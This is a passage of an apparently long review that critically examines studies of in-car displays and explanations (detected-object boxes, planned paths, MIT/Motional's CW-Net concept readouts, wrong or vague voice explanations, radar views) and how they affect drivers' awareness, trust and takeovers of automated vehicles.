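In *From Awareness to Intent*, a simulator study published in April 2026, Wang, He and colleagues showed drivers what the car detected and planned when it failed without warning. The team is based mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They cite Jung and colleagues (2023), who found that projecting a Level 2 car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures, and Feierle and colleagues (2021), who found that an augmented-reality display could help drivers during malfunctions. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare displays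 of detections and planned paths directly, in more varied traffic.

They recruited 48 drivers with an average age of 27, all of whom owned a car with automated driving features or said they were familiar with them. Each driver sat in a moving simulator and supervised a car on a loop through a simulated city, either by day or at night. Twelve drivers had no display, and three other groups of twelve had one of these displays over their view of the road:

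- The detected-objects display put labelled boxes around pedestrians (blue), vehicles and obstacles (red), and signs and traffic lights (yellow).
- The planned-path display drew a green line along the route the car meant to take over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area showing its stopping margin.
- The combined display showed both.

The car failed six times during the drive. In three cases the hazard was visible from the start: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, and the driver had to anticipate it from clues such as a parked car that a pedestrian might step out from behind.

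In one of these scenes, a pedestrian stepped into the road from behind an advertising board on a bend. Drivers without a display saw only the pedestrian. Those with the detected-objects display saw that the pedestrian lacked the usual blue box, and those with the planned-path display saw the green line run through the pedestrian. The combined display was meant to make the mismatch obvious by showing the line running through a pedestrian with no box. None of the failures came with a sound or takeover request.

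In these scenes, the displays could give only limited help before the pedestrian appeared. A pedestrian hidden behind a board has no box even when the car is working properly, so the missing box indicated a failure only once the driver could see the pedestrian. The green line could help slightly earlier by showing that the car did not plan to slow down for the board.

The displays were also more reliable than a real one would be. The researchers added the boxes and lines to prerecorded footage of the drives and left out boxes where they wanted a failure, so a missing box was a strong sign of trouble. A real car's display may often omit bins, bags and distant pedestrians without consequence, and drivers may learn to ignore the omissions.

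### Awareness, trust and takeovers

After every event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they felt. Drivers with the detected-objects display rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display. Ratings ran up to 7 and averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the difference was moderate to large. This display did not significantly change trust, which agrees with what Colley and colleagues found with real footage in 2021.

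The planned path had its clearest effect on trust. Drivers who saw only the path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than drivers without a display, and those who saw the combined display rated it 20.8 points higher. The overall average was 46, and individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

Adding the path to the boxes seems to have made drivers feel less aware. Drivers who saw both rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, and only slightly higher than those without a display. Wang and colleagues suggest that too much or poorly organised information overloaded the drivers, but they did not measure workload separately. SART scores normally fall as the demands of a situation rise, so a busy display can lower the score even if the driver knows just as much.

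Overload does not depend only on how much information drivers see. How easily they can connect it to the scene may matter more. In the 2022 study by Colley and colleagues, it was the predictions about other road users that raised workload (12.4 against 9.9 out of 20) and made the view seem more cluttered (4.2 against 2.5 out of 7). In their 2021 simulation, people were happiest with the augmented-reality version that coloured signs as well as moving objects. On a tablet, adding the signs did not help, perhaps because people had to match each one to the road themselves.

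The effect on takeovers was much less clear. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way in the roughly ten seconds before the collision. By this measure, drivers succeeded in about 85 per cent of the events. They did worse at night and with hidden hazards, but the type of display had no significant effect (p = 0.2). The researchers' variable-selection procedure dropped the display from the statistical model of how early drivers took over.

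Even the 85 per cent is probably generous. The simulator paused as soon as the driver took over, so the experiment did not show whether they would have avoided the hazard. On average, drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h, a plausible speed in a city, needs about 0.8 seconds of lead time to stop if the driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared:

13.9 / (2 × 9) ≈ 0.8 seconds

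The standard deviation was almost a second, so a good many drivers must have left themselves less time than that. Some could have steered clear, but others would have hit the pedestrian even though their takeovers counted as successful.

Wang and colleagues also recorded takeovers when the car had not failed, but they do not compare these between the displays. That comparison would have been useful, because a display that helped drivers catch failures by making them brake at every object that had no box around it would not be much of an improvement.

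### Did awareness lead to takeovers?

Although the displays had no significant effect on takeovers, Wang and colleagues conclude that they helped by raising awareness. They base this on a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, in this case whether the displays affected takeovers through awareness.

The analysis estimates each step and multiplies the results. The detected-objects display raised awareness by 0.840, and each extra point of awareness went with an increase of 0.512 in the tendency to take over. The indirect effect is therefore:

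0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

This figure is a shift in drivers' underlying tendency to take over, measured roughly in standard deviations. If 85 per cent of drivers would take over without the display, a shift of 0.43 would raise the proportion to about 93 per cent. The analysis also estimates the display's direct effect, which is any influence it has on takeovers other than through awareness. The last column adds the two effects.

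| Display | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeovers | Direct effect on takeovers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues interpret this as full mediation, in which the displays increased successful takeovers mainly by improving awareness.

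The results for the planned path show that this conclusion is too strong. Displaying the path had a positive indirect effect on takeovers but a negative direct effect of about the same size, so drivers who saw it were no more likely to take over than drivers without a display. The negative effect could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.3. If so, the data are also too imprecise to show that the display helped.

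Showing detected objects did better, with a sum of 0.44. The direct effect is again very uncertain, with an interval from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the total may well be close to zero. The earlier non-significant result for display type doesn't settle this, because that test already adjusts for awareness. The simplest evidence would have been the number of failures each group caught, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

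Another problem is that drivers rated their awareness after they knew what had happened. Drivers who had just braked for a pedestrian had good reason to rate their awareness higher than drivers who had not reacted at all. Taking over could therefore have raised the ratings, which would partly explain the link between awareness and takeovers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

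Their own results suggest that it did. Drivers who reported feeling safer were also more likely to have taken over. If feelings during the event had caused this link, we would expect the opposite, because people who feel safe have less reason to grab the wheel. A more natural explanation is that drivers felt safer after successfully taking over. The awareness ratings came from the same questionnaires at the same time, so they probably have the same problem.

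However, brain recordings showed that drivers who rated their awareness higher had weaker alpha waves over the back of the brain during the event, a pattern that other research associates with visual attention. These recordings came before the questionnaires, so the ratings probably reflect more than hindsight. But the statistical model explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in alpha waves, and a model in which the displays changed brain activity by raising awareness fitted the data poorly.

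The groups were also small. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between displays, so it could have missed a useful improvement in takeovers. The number of events they analysed is also unclear. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288 events, but the summary of results covers only 218, with no explanation for the difference.

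Two other inconsistencies make the paper harder to rely on. In the main comparison of awareness ratings, only the display of detected objects scored significantly higher than no display, but in the mediation analysis all three displays did. Wang and colleagues also report that awareness was 0.25 points lower at night than by day, yet in the discussion they write that it was higher at night and propose a "night-time vigilance effect" to explain it. Drivers at night did trust the car less and tensed their muscles more often, but any extra vigilance did not make up for the darkness, since they took over more than 0.6 seconds later and their odds of taking over at all were about one-fifteenth of those by day.

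### Higher trust in a failing car

The result for trust is perhaps the most important for passivity. Drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted the car considerably more than those who saw only the hazard. They gave their ratings immediately after events in which the car had failed, when the planned-path display had just shown a line running into the hazard. Seeing that line should, if anything, have lowered their trust.

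A more favourable interpretation is that drivers trusted the car more because they could predict what it would do. A driver who can see that the car is about to make a mistake has less to fear from it. Most events also ended with the driver taking over and the simulator pausing, so few drivers saw the consequences of a failure. A trust questionnaire can't easily distinguish trust in the car to avoid pedestrians from trust in the display to show when it won't.

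The second kind of confidence is useful only if the driver keeps checking the display against the road, and trust tends to reduce checking. Kunze and colleagues found that people who trusted the car more glanced less often at the road and instruments and got more of their tablet task done. On Volvo's test track, drivers who reported high trust began steering later than the others. A planned-path display that raises trust could therefore make drivers less likely to check it against the road.

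Wang and colleagues found no sign that trust delayed takeovers, since trust did not remain in either of their models of takeover performance. But their drivers had little opportunity to become complacent, because they had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met one about every five minutes, with a questionnaire after each. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which examined how drivers steer after the automation fails, warns that participants can become highly practised when researchers repeat a few kinds of failure. Volvo's drivers, by contrast, had half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving before the obstacle appeared.

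On an ordinary commute, the green line would correctly bend around parked cars and stop at red lights for months. Each time it does, the driver has another reason to trust the car, whereas a failure may be visible for only a few seconds. Jansen and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. They showed 50 people real driving videos twice a day for three days, with the car's detections and predictions drawn on them. Trust and felt safety rose, even though the detections and predictions were inconsistent and some participants complained about them. Repeated uneventful rides might have raised trust without any display, but the visible mistakes evidently did not prevent the increase.

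A display of detected objects looks like the better choice for a Level 2 car on this evidence. Both Wang and colleagues and the 2021 study with real footage found that it raised self-rated awareness and left trust about the same. But drivers may stop noticing missing boxes after seeing hundreds of harmless ones, a problem neither study tested. An experiment could test this by giving drivers a realistic, imperfect display for a long drive without incidents, then having the car miss one pedestrian and recording where the drivers looked and when they braked.

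## Explanations taken from the car's own planner: the Motional road tests

Wang and colleagues drew their boxes and lines on prerecorded footage. A carmaker would have to extract the same information from working software. This is hardest for the planner, the part that decides where the car goes. In many self-driving cars, the planner is now a neural network, which learns from examples of driving and contains no rules that a person could read.

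Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe a way around this. They made a planner choose its path using named concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", and showed the values of those concepts to a safety driver in a real car. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, released a preprint in 2024 and published the paper in *Nature* in September 2026. The two versions report different online studies.

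### From candidate paths to named concepts

Motional's experimental planner considers a set of candidate paths, gives each one a score and picks the path with the highest score. It first condenses the sensor data into a long list of numbers, *h*, which summarises the situation. Its last layer, *L*, then turns that summary into scores:

scores = *L*(*h*)

The numbers in *h* have no names, so an engineer who printed them out would learn very little about why the car stopped. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer with two steps and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net:

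*c* = *g*(*h*)

scores = *k*(*c*)

Here *g* is a classifier that estimates how strongly each named concept applies, and *c* is the list of those estimates. The new last layer, *k*, scores the paths from *c* alone and cannot use *h* directly. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's choices so that the car would drive much as before. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that it did, and that driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent in benchmarks against leading planners.

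In a simplified example with invented numbers, the planner has two candidate paths, stopping and driving on, and one concept, "Approaching stopped vehicle", with a value *c* between 0 and 1. Stopping scores 2*c* and driving on scores 1. If *c* is 0.8, stopping scores 1.6 and the planner chooses to stop. If an engineer changed only *c*, to 0.2, stopping would score 0.4 and the planner would choose to drive on.

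### In what sense the explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the car's decision. A language model that describes a drive afterwards may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the steering. CW-Net's concept values do influence the planner's choice, as the toy example shows, because they are the last layer's only inputs. Kenny and colleagues call this causal faithfulness.

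It applies to two of the three tests with a safety driver. In the other test, the car stopped beside parked vehicles. It was running a variant of CW-Net whose classifier worked alongside the planner, and the original last layer still chose the path. Changing a concept's value would therefore have changed the display but not the car's behaviour.

Such a readout can still be informative, because the classifier reads the same summary as the planner. If that summary represented a parked van as a vehicle waiting in traffic, the classifier might detect this. But the summary can also contain information that the planner doesn't use, so a driver who changed their mind about why the car stopped because of the readout could have replaced one wrong cause with another. The parked-vehicle test is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the tests with a cone and a cyclist.

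Even in the main version, causal faithfulness guarantees only that the number next to "Close to cyclist" affected the planner's choice. The number may not measure closeness to a cyclist, and the car may not have done what the planner chose. The cyclist test raised both problems.

### The stop at the traffic cone

On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the readout showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was stopped ahead. The researchers then removed the cone, and the car still stopped.

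Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, and reports that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually fix the behaviour. The explanation also usefully changed the driver's mental model. A driver who knows about the phantom vehicle will expect another stop at the same place, whereas one who blames the cone will expect the car to drive smoothly once the cone is gone and to stop at other cones.

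Of the road tests, this case is the most similar to that of the motorway driver whose car brakes for the shadow of a bridge. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is a why message, and it helps because the driver can check it and see, on an empty road, that it is wrong. A driver who trusted the car more than their own eyes might look for the vehicle instead of pressing the accelerator, but the safety driver had time to work it out over several stops.

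Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's belief, because it showed that the car would stop without it. It was a weaker test of the readout, because the car would also have stopped without the cone if it was reacting to a mark on the road or an error in its map. In CW-Net, the concept's value did feed into the scores, so it could have caused the stop. To confirm this, engineers could replay the recorded scene, lower the value by hand and see whether the planner drove on.

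They would also need to replay the scene with the original planner. CW-Net's last layer acts on what the classifier detects, so a classifier that wrongly detects a stopped vehicle can make the car brake even where the original planner would have carried on. Tomov attributes the phantom to the planner, which is plausible because CW-Net learned to imitate it, but the cone test cannot show whether the error came from the planner or the classifier.

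### The cyclist and the wrong reason for stopping

In the other test, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist. The safety driver believed it was stopping for the cyclist. But the value for "Close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing this.

The researchers' later analysis showed that the driver was right to be cautious. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to use data about cyclists, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The planner kept choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup system overrode them by braking.

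Most of the explanations described so far raised trust or left it unchanged, but this one made a safety driver more cautious about a car that had behaved correctly every time. Volvo's drivers came to expect too much after half an hour of good driving, and a series of safe stops in front of a cyclist could easily have the same effect. The readout gave the safety driver a reason not to trust the car because of those stops alone.

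It also revealed an error that a display of detected objects would have hidden. The perception software had detected the cyclist, so such a display would have drawn the usual box and given the driver even more reason to feel safe. A display of the planned path could have exposed the error, but only if it showed the planner's own path, before the backup corrected it. The corrected path would have stopped short of the cyclist and looked fine.

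MIT News writes that a driver with this information "could reduce speed or engage manual driving mode sooner", but Tomov reports only that the driver took more care. Extra care prevents a collision only if the driver also acts in time, and the tests did not measure how quickly the driver would have braked if the backup had failed.

### What the readout left out

CW-Net explained the planner's chosen path, which was to keep going. It could not explain the stop, because another system had caused it. The list of concepts would not have shown a driver why the car was braking, but it would have given a hint that the obvious explanation was wrong.

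Tomov's claim that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" does not hold in the cyclist test described later in the same article. The car braked although no concept had triggered it, so the explanation accurately described the planner but not the car's behavior.

An explanation of the car's behaviour would have to cover everything that happens between the planner's choice and the braking, which can be a lot in a test vehicle. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that Motional uses to run experimental planners on real cars. The program treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and uses it to work out limits on where the car may be at each moment, including how far it must stay behind other road users. It then calculates a smooth path within those limits.

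This can make a bad planner look good. In simulations of 1,602 Las Vegas traffic scenes, Heim and colleagues tested different versions of the program with a single planner, which was not the one used in the CW-Net tests. Front collisions fell from 0.063 per scene (about one in 16 scenes) when the program allowed only for fixed obstacles to 0.008 (one in 125) when it also allowed for moving ones. On a test track, the planner twice failed to stop for the vehicle ahead with the weaker version, and the safety driver had to take over. No takeovers were needed with the stronger versions.

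The planner was equally flawed throughout, but a driver using the stronger version would have seen far fewer signs of its flaws. Kenny and colleagues also used Lab2Car to put their planner on the car. The preprint does not specify whether Lab2Car or another backup stopped the car for the cyclist.

A backup usually has limits of its own, so a supervising driver who mistakes its braking for the planner's will expect the car to manage in places where the backup can't help. A dashboard light showing that the backup was braking would have exposed the problem more directly than the cyclist reading did. This how message would also have been more useful than "Car is braking", because it would have shown that the planner had failed.

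### How far to believe a low reading

The cyclist reading was low, and the planner indeed did not take cyclists into account. But a reading can also be low because the classifier is bad at recognising cyclists, and the preprint's accuracy figures make that a serious possibility.

In the preprint, the classifier's overall precision, the share of its positive readings that were correct, was 23 per cent, so when it indicated a concept, it was wrong about three times out of four. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds), was 0.31 out of 1. If both figures summarise the same predictions, recall was about a half.

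A classifier with low precision can still be informative about rare events. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle ahead, and that the classifier finds 50 of them but also gives 167 false alarms. Its precision is 50 / 217, or 23 per cent. A positive reading therefore raises the chance of a stopped vehicle from 1 per cent to 23 per cent, which is useful to an engineer with time to investigate. But a driver who sees three false labels for every true one will probably stop reading them.

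For the cyclist concept, CW-Net's recall was 0.42 and its precision rounded to 0.00, so fewer than one in 200 of its positive readings were correct. Random guessing could produce the same scores if fewer than 0.5 per cent of scenes contained a cyclist. A program that indicated a cyclist 42 per cent of the time, regardless of the scene, would find 42 per cent of the cyclists, and its precision would equal the share of scenes that contained one.

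The classifier may not be to blame for these poor scores. If the planner received no data about cyclists in these accuracy tests, as in the road test, then its summary contained little or nothing about them, and even an excellent classifier would have had to guess. The scores alone can't establish whether the classifier failed to find the information or the planner didn't have it.

The driver in the car could not distinguish them either. Suppose that a driver initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the planner is blind to cyclists, and that a blind planner always produces a low reading. Suppose also that with a planner that does use cyclist data, the classifier misses 58 per cent of cyclists, as a recall of 0.42 implies. After one low reading, the chance that the planner is blind is:

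0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.58) ≈ 0.16

The reading justifies slightly more suspicion but is hardly enough for a conclusion. Repeated low readings add limited evidence, because a classifier that misses a cyclist once is likely to miss the same cyclist again. The driver's caution was still sensible, because slowing down is a minor inconvenience compared with hitting a cyclist. Only the researchers' analysis established that the planner had not detected the cyclist.

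The opposite error would be more dangerous. The low value for "Close to cyclist" made this driver more cautious, but a high value would have falsely reassured the driver that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The classifier's precision was too poor for a high value to be reliable evidence of that.

### Why good driving does not validate the labels

The labels could be badly wrong even though the last layer relies entirely on the concepts and the car drives about as well as before. CW-Net resembles a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which also inserts a layer of named concepts into an already trained network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that such models can remain accurate even when the concepts are random and meaningless.

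A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the planner's summary consists of two numbers, the gap to the vehicle ahead (*a*) and the sharpness of the next bend (*b*). Someone mixes them arbitrarily and calls the first mixture "cyclist" and the second "pedestrian":

cyclist = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

pedestrian = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*

The last layer can undo the mixing:

0.6 × cyclist + 0.8 × pedestrian = *a*

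0.8 × cyclist − 0.6 × pedestrian = *b*

It has recovered the gap and the bend exactly, so the car can drive as well as before. The two values also cause every decision the planner makes. But neither has anything to do with cyclists or pedestrians, and they would badly mislead a driver who read them on a dashboard.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a more general version of this, which holds when there are at least as many concepts as independent numbers in the summary. In their experiments on image recognition, random concepts were competitive with real ones. They did not test CW-Net, whose concepts are better than random because its classifier learned from labelled scenes. But the small difference in driving performance does not show whether the labels are right. That requires comparing them with the scenes, as the preprint did with its precision and recall figures.

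A milder form of the same problem, called leakage, occurs when a concept's value also carries other information. Moreau (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, argues that a model of this kind gives faithful explanations only if it detects the concepts accurately and each value represents nothing except its own concept. For instance, the value for "Close to cyclist" might rise slightly whenever the car is near a kerb, and the last layer might learn to use it to detect kerbs. The value would then influence the steering because of a kerb, though its name mentions only cyclists.

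Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that a classifier can lose accuracy on scenes that look different from its training data. A private track with a lone cone or a staged cyclist may be such a scene. This is a problem for a supervising driver, because the planner is most likely to fail in unusual scenes, which is also when the driver most needs the labels to be correct.

### Predictions and corrected beliefs

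One driver's change of mind could easily be a fluke, so Kenny and colleagues also ran online studies with larger groups. These studies mainly measured people's mental models of the car, which are different from trust or awareness of the road. Researchers can check whether a belief such as "the car stopped because of the cone" is true, whereas a trust questionnaire has no correct answers. Researchers can also ask people to predict what the car will do next and compare the predictions with what it does.

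In the preprint, 120 participants rated their agreement with the wrong belief about the car. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The later *Nature* version has different numbers of participants, and its figures should take precedence. According to The Rundown, one study in that version involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without such expertise, and another analysed 99 people after attention checks. Explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, and in the 99-person study this included surprising events.

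The 99-person study compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a fairer test than comparing them with a blank screen, because both groups had something to read. It also resembles the Stanford comparison, with speed and steering as the how message and most of the concepts as why messages. Better predictions mean better projection (Endsley's level 3), which is where the Volvo drivers who crashed went wrong.

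However, this study's recordings came from drives on public roads with a person at the wheel. If participants were predicting how the recorded car would move, the concepts had not caused those movements. The labels may have helped simply by describing the traffic, much as "Running pedestrian detected" helped viewers in the study by Avetisyan and colleagues. That would be a real benefit, but any reasonably accurate description of the scene could provide it, whether or not it came from the planner.

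Kenny and colleagues left a fourth scenario out of the preprint's results because the readout had named the wrong cause of the car's behaviour. That scenario is at least as informative as those they included, since participants changed their beliefs in response to the readout anyway. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a correct explanation works. But the two-point drop therefore comes only from scenarios in which the readout was right, and a driver on the road would also see wrong readouts.

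It also suggests that the participants were following the readout more than judging it. When the readout is correct, someone who believes whatever it shows will look like someone whose mental model has been corrected. To tell the two apart, a study would have to mix correct and incorrect readouts and test whether people changed their minds more often for the correct ones.

### A professional driver on a private track

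Of the people who received explanations in the studies described so far, the Motional safety driver came closest to real supervision. The car was real, it drove itself, and the driver was responsible for stopping it if it went wrong. But the driver was an experienced professional whose job was to look for faults in an experimental planner, and there were engineers on board. An ordinary Level 2 driver who sees a low number beside "Close to cyclist" has nobody to ask about it and no particular reason to suspect the planner.

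CW-Net's project page, as summarised by The Rundown, describes the system as a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. It adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. The driver had that time on the track, where the car met the same cone and the same cyclist repeatedly, and could notice an odd reading on one approach and use it on the next.

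The readout therefore did more to teach the driver than to warn of danger. This was valuable because the driver learned about this particular planner's weakness during the drive, rather than in a class beforehand as some of Volvo's drivers did. Engineers may also get much of the benefit, because they can correct a missing input for every car at once. But if the backup had failed on the first approach, the driver would have had to read the number, doubt the planner and brake, all within a few seconds.

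## Explanations that are wrong or too vague to check

In most of the experiments described so far, the explanations were correct because the researchers wrote them. A real car will sometimes give a wrong explanation, which could mislead the driver. But a driver who notices the error learns that something in the car is not working properly.

### Identical driving, wrong explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations while keeping the car's driving the same. They showed simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds to 232 people in the United States, whose average age was 24. The scenes included a pedestrian jumping into the road, an object falling off a vehicle at night and a car reversing in a parking lot. They made 27 scenes and later dropped three in which the car's driving was imperfect.

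Each person saw nine scenes three times, with a different version of the explanation each time. The explanation appeared on the dashboard, and a synthetic voice read it out. One version was accurate, one gave the wrong reason, and one gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason. The examples below come from a scene in which the car brakes for a pedestrian. The ratings are averages across all scenes, on scales from 0 to 10.

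| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Share who would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
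| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence fell, since people had watched the same driving each time.

These results concern trust and stated preferences. Nobody in the study supervised a car or could take over, and the researchers did not test situation awareness. The design may also have exaggerated the differences, because people saw the same clip with a correct explanation and two wrong ones, which made the errors easy to spot. Kaufman and colleagues cite a non-driving study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations.

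### Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake

Whether people were right to lose confidence depends on where the explanation came from. If a separate program describes the drive, a wrong explanation shows only that this program is unreliable. But if the explanation comes from the software that drives the car, "a cyclist is crossing" means the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, and next time the mistake might matter. Viewers can't tell from a video which kind of program produced the explanation, so some loss of confidence was reasonable.

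People also seem to have considered what the error could lead to. Their confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if carried out than when it was harmless. A supervising driver who hears "Merging right" with a lorry alongside should take hold of the wheel, even if the announcement later turns out to be a fault in the voice system.

Kaufman and colleagues are mainly concerned that wrong explanations will put people off a car that drives well. They suggest separate indicators to reassure riders that the car is still driving properly when an explanation fails, though they acknowledge this could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems are connected. In a Level 2 car, such reassurance could lead the driver to ignore a wrong explanation that would otherwise be a useful warning.

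The share of people who chose to rely on the car rose by about 6 percentage points with each extra point of scene difficulty and fell by about 7 with each extra point of potential harm. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own driving in difficult scenes. That is understandable in a passenger, but a supervisor who thinks this way will rely on the car in traffic where it may also perform poorly.

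A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes and less in harmful ones. These opposite effects are hard to interpret because there were only 24 scenes, and ratings of difficulty and harm mostly rose together. When the action was wrong as well, the loss of comfort did not clearly depend on either rating.

### Vague explanations conceal errors

A carmaker could avoid many wrong explanations by making its explanations vaguer. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the car has correctly recognised a van or mistaken it for a bus. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this at Oxford with 39 people. Each took three rides of about four or five minutes in a virtual-reality simulation of a Level 4 car.

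In one ride, the voice called pedestrians "road users", every other moving thing a "vehicle" and traffic lights "traffic signs", and it did not say what colour the lights were. In the other two, it used specific names, which revealed the car's errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or describing a green light as switched off. None of the errors affected the driving. Passengers could not take over, but they could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The ratings are out of 7.

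| Ride | Explanations with visible errors | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that contained one small error. They were more anxious during the ride whose explanations contained many errors than during either of the others. On that ride they also felt more inclined to take over than on the vague ride, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. Each ride followed a different route, which may explain part of these differences.

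Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers benefit from specific explanations when the car's perception is nearly perfect, but a supervising driver also needs them when it is less reliable. One passenger wrote of the ride with vague explanations that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", because the explanations were correct. They were correct only because they left out whatever the car might have got wrong. A Level 2 driver who drew the same conclusion would trust the car more without evidence.

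Another passenger, in the ride with many errors, would have liked to look at the buildings but "wanted to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision". The passenger was unhappy, but a Level 2 driver should monitor the vehicle in this way.

The eye-tracking data suggest that others may have done the same. The researchers compared passengers' gaze with that of a team member who had kept watching the lane and the relevant road users. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to the team member's in the ride with many errors and furthest from it in the specific ride with one error. However, this evidence is weak because the paper's discussion contradicts the published averages by describing the many-errors ride as having the highest divergence.

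Specific explanations also have a drawback for supervisors, because many of the errors they reveal will be trivial. A driver who hears a van called a bus ten times a day may stop listening and miss a serious error, such as the car calling a pedestrian a traffic cone. Explanations may work better if they are specific only about what changes the driving, such as whether something is a person, is moving or is in the car's path.

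### Information that drivers can check

Even a specific explanation has limited use if the driver cannot compare it with anything. In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022), 28 people sat in a simulated car that overtook slower vehicles on a rural road in fog. They could see 50 metres ahead, but the car's simulated radar worked through the fog. The researchers had told them about the radar and asked them to intervene whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Pressing the brake made the car abandon the manoeuvre, brake sharply and pull back in.

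At 100 km/h, the car covered 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. An oncoming car travelling at the same speed would have met it 0.9 seconds after becoming visible. No driver could judge by eye whether it was safe to overtake, so they had to decide whether to trust the radar.

Half the drivers had a display that showed the road and any oncoming traffic from above. Half of each group met oncoming cars during the drive, which made four groups of seven. Drivers with both the display and the oncoming traffic could watch a car appear on the screen and then emerge from the fog when expected. They rejected 18 per cent of the overtaking manoeuvres, compared with an average of 68 per cent in the other three groups. With four manoeuvres per driver, that is about 5 of 28 manoeuvres compared with 57 of 84.

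Both groups with the display had the same equipment, but only one had seen evidence that it worked. Drivers who could not check the display trusted the car less than drivers with no display. The groups were very small, and the combined effect of display and traffic on rejections was only just significant (p = 0.040), so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Still, the result fits what happened on Volvo's test track, where drivers' own experience of the car also seemed to influence them more than what researchers had told them.

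Woide and colleagues recommend showing such a display all the time, so that drivers can check it in easy conditions before they depend on it. This seems right, because drivers who see a message only in emergencies have to trust it when they have the least time to check it.

### When fewer interventions are safer

This experiment measured how often drivers intervened, which is rare in research on explanations. The car could always overtake safely, so drivers who rejected the manoeuvre caused sharp braking unnecessarily. Woide and colleagues therefore reasonably count fewer rejections as an improvement.

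The same result would be dangerous with a radar that sometimes missed a car. Watching a few cars emerge on time is weak evidence that the radar never misses one. If it missed one car in ten, independently each time, a driver who carefully checked the display against ten cars would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no misses and concluding that the display was reliable.

Suppose the display lowered rejections from 68 to 18 per cent whether or not overtaking was safe, and that one overtaking manoeuvre in 1,000 would end in a head-on collision unless the driver rejected it. Over 1,000 manoeuvres, drivers would reject about 500 fewer safe ones, but their chance of rejecting the dangerous one would also fall by 50 percentage points. This trade would be worthwhile only if a head-on collision were less than about 1,000 times as bad as braking hard once for no reason, and it is surely worse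 than that.

A better display would reduce rejections mainly when the car was right. To test whether a display does this, researchers would have to include some overtaking manoeuvres that the driver should stop, and report needless interventions separately from missed failures.

### Driving models that write their own reasons

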